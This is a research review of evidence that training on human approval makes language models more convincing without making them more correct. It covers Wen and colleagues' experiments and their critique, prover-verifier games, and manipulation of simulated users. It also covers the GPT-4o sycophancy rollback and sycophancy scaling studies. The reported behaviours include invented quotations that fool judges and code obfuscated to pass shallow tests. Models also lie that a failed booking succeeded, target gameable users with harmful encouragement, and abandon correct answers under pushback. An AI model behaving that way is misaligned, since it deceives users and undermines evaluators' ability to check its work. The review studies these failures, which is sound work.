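The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the model had to write a Python program that solved an algorithmic problem.

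Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first created the base policies by training Llama 2 to imitate 531 examples of answers with supporting arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 correct programs.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two models and pick the better answer. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The results of this rule matched the judges' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with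 0.63 between one judge and another and 0.49 between the judges and the full set of tests.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on answers the model gave before and after RLHF. Reading judges had three minutes and could consult the passage, but most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the judges could check at most one or two quotations. Programming judges had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

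The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round. Some of the dropped reading judges had agreed with whatever the model argued. The judges who remained were probably harder to fool than typical raters.

### Where the extra approval went

In all three settings, approval rose, correctness hardly changed and the judges made more errors:

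| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | about 52% to about 50% | little or no gain | little or no gain, from about 35% |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

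The false positive rate rose by 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the last two increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%". Reading these as relative increases would understate the change, because each rate rose by half or more in relative terms.

For the general reward, the figures Wen and colleagues report imply that practically all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so approval minus correctness rose by 11.2. That difference equals the share of answers that were wrong but approved minus the share that were right but rejected. The error rate, which is the sum of those two shares, rose by 7.4 points. The share of wrong but approved answers must therefore have risen by 9.3 points, while the share of right but rejected answers fell by 1.9. The share of right answers that were approved, out of all answers, stayed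 almost the same. Practically all the extra approval for the programs also went to wrong ones if their correctness stayed level.

The task-specific reward had a different effect. If correctness stayed level there too, wrong answers that judges approved rose by about 11 percentage points, and correct answers that they rejected rose by about 5, so greater leniency can't explain this result. The judges' error rate was 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

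The false positive rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting. All three increases exceed the margin of error of about 14 points for a sample that size. The exact figures are still rough, since the two reading experiments started from the same base policy, but its false positive rate was 41.0 percent on one set of questions and 46.7 percent on the other. The researchers also seem to have collected only about one verdict per answer, since at the times they report, one verdict on every answer in the main experiments would take about 126 hours, and the whole study used 150.

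### Whether the judges were to blame

To check whether a few gullible judges had produced the increase in errors, Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate on the two versions of the model. In the reading experiments, the error rate was higher after RLHF for 76 percent of judges under the general reward and 71 percent under the task-specific reward. In the programming experiment, it was higher for nine of the ten judges. If training had no effect on the average judge, increases this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 in each reading experiment and about 5 times in 100 in the programming experiment. The programming result only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance, partly because the experiment had so few judges.

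The judges seem to have kept trying. Reading judges used their full three minutes with both versions, and programming judges wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs.

Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often marked wrong answers as right with full confidence. On the programming task, judges mostly moved to 75 percent confidence instead. The researchers suspect that these students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. Because the payment scheme discouraged judges from saying they were unsure, these changes in confidence are weaker evidence than the verdicts.

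### How the wrong answers persuaded

The judges explained their verdicts, and the researchers used these explanations to work out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it better. One question asked why a doctor had examined an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. The right answer is that his species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions claimed that his disguise was too good, and each supported this with an invented quotation from the doctor. The judge who saw the earlier version rejected the answer because the quotation did not support it. The judge who saw the trained version approved the answer, writing that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was, but only the model's commentary mentions a disguise, not the invented quotation.

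The trained model also argued more consistently. In one example, the judge noticed that the base policy began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended the same wrong option throughout. Some of its other arguments used real but irrelevant quotations from the passage, or contained errors about cause and effect that were harder to spot than the base policy's.

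In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were better at passing the judges' tests and harder to read, with more branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). In one example, the base policy's program passed 58.1 percent of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was so clear that the judge saw a missing case without running it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6 percent, but its structure was so tangled that the judge relied on three tests, and the program passed all three.

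Judges often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. That could be a trick that gets programs past a quick inspection, but avoiding crashes is also part of writing good code. Apart from the measures of code complexity, the evidence on tactics comes from selected examples, so we can't tell how often each tactic occurred.

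### A perfect reward and a failed probe

Wen and colleagues ran their control, which rewards only correct answers, on both the reading and programming tasks. On the 160 reading questions that judges saw, correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did under the ordinary rewards. That comparison is harder to interpret because the control's arguments were unconvincing. The programming comparison is cleaner because a program has no separate argument that training could neglect. Judges of the control's programs became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched whether the programs were correct.

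The probe that failed on the trained programming model came from an earlier team, who had built it for a model with deliberately planted faults. It compared the model's internal activity when answering "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. On that model, it separated faulty programs from sound ones with a score of 99.3 percent, where 50 is chance. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings, but the method still failed on their own model. The failure is a reason to be cautious about relying on such probes, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

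### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their critique in December 2025, and it later appeared on ICLR's 2026 blog track. They had wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, nearly always A in some runs and B in others. The base policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 percent of the time, which the original team had not known.

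Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the text. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, although Llama 2 could have processed 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6 percent of training examples and 86.4 percent of validation examples. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but with the full stories it correctly answered 95 percent of the training questions and 92 percent of the validation questions, so it was probably a reasonable judge of what information they required.

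The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. They therefore could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot, and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

This gives the result a much simpler explanation. If A and B are correct equally often, a policy that always answers B will be right about half the time. Training can only improve its argument for B. Correctness stays near 50 percent because neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to raise it. The 98 percent figure comes from the critics' own runs, and the original models may have been less extreme. Wen and colleagues' published examples of trained answers include both letters, although these could come from the two different reading models.

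### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things at once. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts up to 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model's input showed which quotations really came from the story.

Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, while in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50. The trained model also chose the two letters fairly evenly. A training curve in the critique's appendix starts lower, at 36 percent, and ends at 70. The start below 50 percent probably means that some answers ran out of space before naming a letter, so part of the rise may come from learning to finish. But finishing more answers could not raise a guessing model's accuracy above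 50 percent, so the final accuracy suggests that the model also learned to answer better.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed it. The critics did not test those two changes separately because they had little computing time and each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

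The critics also claim that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for the reward hacking they observed. This doesn't fit their own result, because the hacking did not return when they restored the fault. They have a stronger argument that the original finding is fragile. The finding may not apply to other models if a newer model was enough to remove the pattern, or it may depend on details that a developer might easily change if different prompts were enough.

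The critics' definition of reward hacking is also a problem, because it requires reward to rise and accuracy to fall. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the main evidence that the model had learned to mislead came from the human judges. A policy whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more convincing would not meet the critics' definition, but it would be what Wen and colleagues were worried about. No judges saw the answers in the run with shortened stories, so we don't know whether this happened there.

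No one measured the false positive rate in the corrected run either. Accuracy in that run rose from 49 to 72 percent. If the false positive rate rose as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, wrong answers that judges approved would fall from about 24 to about 20 percent of all answers, but each remaining wrong answer would be much more likely to fool a judge. The corrected run therefore shows that training can make the model more accurate when it has the text, but not whether the remaining wrong answers become more convincing.

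### The reply

The original researchers defended the experiment. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. They argue that popular reinforcement learning software often shortens inputs, and that although leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, many others cannot. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to read a long article for every answer.

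The second defence is partly reasonable. People do rate answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will have the same blind spot. But cutting the policy's text resembles training a model on questions it has no means of answering, and doesn't imitate anything about raters. Such training can happen, for instance with obscure facts, and the model can then increase its reward only by sounding right. This is a much narrower case than RLHF in general.

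Chandna and colleagues object that the paper by Wen and colleagues did not mention either choice. They also point out that the earlier studies it was modeled on gave judges other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool for verifying quotations. They are right that the paper did not disclose the shortened stories. The objection about the reward model is less clear-cut, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs and does not include the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code did supply part of it, so few readers would have guessed that the reward model got none. The paper also describes its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts them with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. Readers could reasonably take this to mean that the policy had the text it was answering questions about.

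### Could the control have improved?

The control trained on correct answers became more accurate, which may seem odd if most of the reading questions were unanswerable. Wen and colleagues treat that improvement as a sign that their training code worked.

The two findings are compatible if the improvement was small. Suppose the policy has enough text to answer 13.6 percent of the questions, as GPT-4o's verdicts on the validation set suggest, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy could then reach about 57 percent (13.6 percent plus half of the remaining 86.4 percent). The base policy scored about 52 percent, so the gain could be about 5 points. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o counted only questions that the text settled unambiguously, and a partial clue or the wording of the options could still help. A gain of 15 or 20 points would be hard to reconcile with the critics'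 estimate. Wen and colleagues do not discuss the size of the gain, and a gain of about 5 points on 160 questions would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

Even a large gain would not answer the objection to the reward models. The control received its reward from the answer key, which was right about every question, including those the policy couldn't answer, so an argument for a wrong option earned nothing, however convincing it was. The ordinary reward models had no answer key and no way to tell a true claim about the story from a false one. The control shows only that the optimisation worked and that the choice of reward mattered.

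The control presumably worked with the same shortened stories, yet its wrong answers misled judges much less. So the missing text probably wasn't enough to make the model misleading unless training also rewarded convincing arguments, whether or not they were true.

### The programming result

The objections to the programming experiment are weaker. Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated about 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, too few for some of the benchmark's own solutions. They suggest this may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not retrain a programming model to check, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

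Most of the descriptions were complete, and the base policy solved about 35 percent of the problems, so it was possible to earn reward by writing correct programs. The control supports this, because it presumably faced the same limits and its correctness rose when it had to pass every test. Correctness barely changed under the reward for passing two simple tests.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers built much of the link between the reward and the judges into the experiment. They knew that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing simple tests. Unsurprisingly, its wrong programs also passed the judges' tests. No reward model learned from human ratings, so the experiment did not test whether a learned reward model would have picked up the judges' habits. Some of the increase in the false positive rate may also come from wrong programs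 that were almost correct.

The programming experiment does support a conditional version of the fourth premise. If training rewards programs for passing the checks that hurried people make, people making similar checks will approve more of the wrong programs. The judges wrote their own tests, which the model had not seen in training, so the effect went beyond the two tests that earned the reward. The experiment needs repeating because it had ten judges and its result was close to the threshold of significance.

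### How much weight the evidence can bear

The reading experiment is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF stops making models more accurate. The set-up gave the policy little chance to improve, and when the critics supplied the missing text, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. For the same reason, the large increases in the false positive rate are poor estimates of the increase a competent developer should expect.

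The human verdicts are still some evidence that arguments selected to score well with a reward model that can't check the facts will also persuade people who can check only a few of them. Judges had the full passage, which neither the policy nor the reward model did, yet the trained model's wrong answers misled them more often. This supports the fourth premise in cases where the model can't find the right answer and the judge needs a lot of effort to establish it. Where the model can find the right answer, the corrected run gives some reason for optimism, but it included no human judges.

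No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with human judges. In a related experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The experiment measured how often misleading language appeared but did not test whether it led people to believe wrong answers. A direct test would repeat the corrected run and give people three minutes and the full story to judge answers from before and after training.

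## Further evidence from training experiments and a deployed model

Work other than the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues also provides evidence on the third and fourth premises. Researchers have trained models to give correct answers, to satisfy simulated users and to please real ones, and OpenAI has described releasing a model trained partly on user feedback. None of this work compares people's verdicts with an answer key both before and after a model was trained on approval.

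### Correct answers that people could not check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, not on a rater's approval. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

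The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions.

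Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so the extra errors don't just reflect a change in how often the model was right. But the researchers report overall accuracy, not separate hit and false positive rates, so the contractors may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more right ones, or both. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because the instructions asked for a verdict on the whole solution, while the automatic grader checked only the final answer. Rejecting a solution with garbled reasoning but a correct final answer presumably counted as an error.

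This result makes a fall in raters' accuracy harder to interpret, because accuracy can fall when a model becomes hard to follow, even if the model was never rewarded for convincing people. A rise in the false positive rate on matched questions is better evidence of sophistry.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that answer questions about images. It argues that training for accuracy alone may make a model's hallucinations (details it has made up) harder for people to detect. The researchers changed the training to account for how difficult errors are to check. Overall accuracy improved, and in a blinded study people found the new models' hallucinations easier and quicker to detect.

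### Training a model to convince a checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by training the model, which they call the prover, against a much weaker model, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Training alternated between the two:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so.
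3. The researchers added the new solutions to the training data and trained a fresh verifier, so tricks that had fooled the last one were less likely to work again.

In the version that worked best, a wrong solution that scored 2 points above the average for its problem and role earned 2 points in the sneaky role and lost 2 in the helpful role. Any solution that scored below average lost 1 point in either role, whether it was right or wrong.

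Over successive rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and the contractors judged them more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this shortfall by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so they are easy to check.

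These results suggest that clarity carries over from a model that checks solutions to people who check them. The fourth premise requires that deception carry over too, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, which suggests that errors selected to get past a model also get past people. But this was a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The sneaky prover was also an intended sophist, since it earned reward for being wrong.

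Another run in the pilot was closer to RLHF, in that the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. Enough training against an early verifier drove the share of right solutions below 20 percent, which strongly supports the third premise in this setting. The contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three rounds tested. However, this test compared the ends of successive rounds, not the model before and after training, so it provides little evidence about whether the training made people easier to fool.

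### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

*Machine Bullshit* tested models trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier project by largely the same researchers. In the main test, a shopper asks for a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and can see only the prices. The model has private information about the cheapest product, which may show that the product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or give no indication either way.

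The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 told the shopper that the product had the feature:

| What the model's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers used equal numbers of each case. If admitting ignorance counts as correct when the model has no information, correctness fell from about 71 to 44 percent, while satisfaction rose. Another model classified the claims, but this is a fairly simple task with a known answer. The evidence on rhetoric is less firm, because people labeling phrases as empty or misleading barely agreed with one another. Each of the four misleading habits also rose by only about 8 to 10 percent on 2,400 scenarios involving other kinds of assistant, compared with 27 to 58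 percent in the shop.

To find out whether the model still represented the truth, *Machine Bullshit* introduces a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement when asked a multiple-choice question and whether it asserts that statement to the shopper. An index of 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. An index of 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

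The behavior may be simpler than "indifference to truth" suggests. A model that says yes to nearly everything will also have an index close to 1, because its claims hardly vary with its beliefs, and the table fits that explanation quite well. Training could produce this as a simple habit, because shoppers who can't see a product's features will be happier with a yes, at least until the product arrives.

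The study also examined the purchases evaluators made after these conversations. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well a purchase served the buyer. This links misleading language to worse decisions, but only as a statistical association. The study did not compare how often people believed true and false claims.

*RLHS* tested a remedy in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it. In simulations and experiments with people, this led to better outcomes than immediate feedback and kept satisfaction high. So part of the problem may be that developers collect ratings too early.

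### Finding the users who can be manipulated

A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models, mainly a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

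In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles the example from Lang and colleagues, where hiding a failed installation improved the log the rater saw. In the other settings, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, including in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters.

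At first, such behaviour could win over every simulated user. The researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could earn their approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why so few gameable users can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give encouragement a score of 1 and honest advice a score of 0, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that is honest with everyone averages 0.98. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1. The gain over honesty is small, but nothing in the ratings offsets it. The user's background is part of the prompt, so training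 can reward different behaviour for different backgrounds.

If the model can't tell users apart, it has to find a policy that does well on average. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied this case by training models to satisfy a mixed population of users. The models became more likely to endorse what users had done, but could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't. In signal detection terms, the models' threshold moved while their d′ stayed about the same.

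The experiments by Williams and colleagues support the third premise, since behaviour that exploited flaws in the feedback became common under optimisation. They did not test the fourth premise, because no real person judged the answers. The researchers also wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would respond similarly. That seems plausible, but we can't learn from these experiments how many such people there are or how easily a model could identify them.

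Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding safety data to the training, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of booking instead.

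### Why user feedback differs from annotators' ratings

Paid annotators usually judge answers to prompts they didn't write, and the model knows nothing about them individually. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can then learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages may reveal what that user believes, fears or hopes to hear, and a model that remembers earlier conversations has even more information about the user. The difference between annotators and users is smaller when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, since their messages can reveal the same things.

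Annotators also follow instructions and have to rate the answers they receive, whereas users choose what to rate and when. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes several consequences. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. The developers chose not to train directly on predicted user feedback and used it only as one of the scores for choosing among candidate answers.

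*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes developers who did optimise for such a signal, using a reward model trained to predict when users would react to a message with a "Love" icon. They trained two models with this reward and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with a moderate weight on the reward and by 28 percent with a heavier one. The model trained with the heavier weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. If users tend to reward goodbyes, as *CharacterFlywheel* reports, saying goodbye early could be a way to collect reactions.

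These reactions from real people are evidence that a learned reward can predict approval outside training, which the fourth premise requires. But they seemed to reflect mainly the model's personality, and they do not show whether users approved of more wrong answers.

User feedback still contains information that annotators lack. The user may know whether the program ran or whether the advice suited her circumstances, which an annotator who sees only the answer often can't know. But a single thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user checked the answer or simply enjoyed it.

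### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what went wrong with the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The first post attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This explanation fits the experiments above, but neither post reports a comparison with the added reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed.

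OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test against the existing one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

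The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

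Approval was a poor release criterion here partly because the company had also used it in training. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to do well on those ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether the model had become more useful or merely more agreeable. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a similar problem when the same raters are used for training and evaluation. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but the company had not trained the model to please them, so their unease was a more independent warning.

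The episode is weaker evidence that training on approval makes people believe wrong answers. OpenAI published no figures for correctness before and after the update, and the behaviour it described was mostly flattery and bad encouragement. The problem also became obvious to people within days, although the reward had not captured it. A subtler change might have taken much longer to find, because a single agreeable reply may seem harmless and the pattern may be visible only across many conversations.

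OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In the first post, OpenAI said it would give users more control over the model's personality and weight long-term satisfaction heavily in feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide when users tire of flattery or see the consequences of bad advice, but it won't help when they never discover that an answer was wrong.

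## Whether sycophancy grows with model size

The fifth premise is that the effect grows with a model's capability. Sycophancy is a good test of this because researchers can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes, as they have done since 2022 with models of many sizes. But sycophancy is only one way to win approval for a wrong answer, and a model that stopped agreeing with its users could still write convincing false proofs.

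### Four kinds of measurement

| What the researchers measure | Example | Is there a gold label? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a stated opinion | A user describes her political views and asks a political question, and the model picks the answer she would pick | Only if the opinion concerns a fact |
| Abandoning a right answer | The model correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, the user objects, and the model switches to India | Yes |
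| Accepting a false premise | A user asks for a proof of a false theorem, and the model supplies one | Yes |
| Endorsing the user's conduct | A user describes making someone wait out of spite, and the model approves | No, only other people's opinions |

The rice example comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Some newer tests apply pressure for longer. One of them, SYCON Bench, measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

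Changing an answer after a user objects isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. When the correct answer is known, researchers can separate changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right. Otherwise, they can show that a model gives different answers to different people, but not which answer is wrong.

None of these measures records whether anyone believed the model. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticises the field for not studying how people perceive the answers.

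### The early trend

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. They tested Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it, according to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

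Wei and colleagues found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8 percent, and going from 62 to 540 billion raised it another 10 percent. (These are probably percentage points, since the measure is the share of answers that match the user's view.) Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, raised agreement by 26 percent in the smallest model.

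Much of this increase had nothing to do with human approval, so it supports the fifth premise less strongly than it appears to. The original PaLM models had not been through RLHF, and instruction tuning trains a model to imitate given answers without using raters' judgments as a reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion, and that instruction tuning may make models less able to distinguish a user's opinions from her instructions. The survey questions also had no right answers, so agreeing with the user was not an error.

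The researchers wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, so that the correct answer was known. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, all the models tended to agree too, even the largest, which had shown they could tell the sums were false.

Sycophancy was fairly easy to reduce. Wei and colleagues generated claims whose truth was known, attached a random user's agreement or disagreement to each one, and trained the models to ignore that opinion. They removed any claim that the model got wrong without an opinion present, since a model that doesn't know the truth can't learn to prefer it to the user's view. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips. Agreement with the user on the survey questions fell by between 4.7 and 10 percent. On the false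 sums, the training worked better for larger models, which now rejected nearly all of them whatever the user said, while the smallest model began to accept all of them.

### What raters and preference models chose

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five were sycophantic in several ways. They praised an argument more when users said they liked it and less when users said they disliked it. If a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistants discussed it as hers, although they could identify the real author when asked. When users challenged correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

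Even a tentative suggestion from the user could change a model's answer. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen as the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate, but agreed it was nitrogen when the user suggested that and added that he was really not sure. Such suggestions lowered accuracy most in Llama 2, by up to 27 percent, and least in GPT-4.

The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these descriptions with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of what raters preferred, though not always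 the best. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but by the covariance argument above, strong optimisation can greatly amplify a small, consistent advantage. This analysis is therefore some evidence for the link that Shapira and colleagues did not test, between raters' choices and the reward for agreement. However, it depends on GPT-4's descriptions of the answers, and raters may have been responding to something that tends to accompany agreement.

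Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the same preference model produced fewer answers that wrongly agreed with the user or repeated the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

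The most direct test used 266 common misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. To get a persuasive answer endorsing each misconception, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used a preference model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts.

Claude 2's preference model scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This mostly shows that the model gave low scores to short answers with no explanation. The endorsement usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

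The crowdworkers had not expressed the misconceptions, so they had no personal stake in hearing agreement. They erred because they couldn't tell a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth. That supports the part of the fifth premise about tasks people can't easily check. The preference model's result is harder to interpret because Claude 2 had defined which misconceptions counted as hard. If the two models shared false beliefs, the preference model would do worst on the "hardest" misconceptions almost automatically.

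### False theorems

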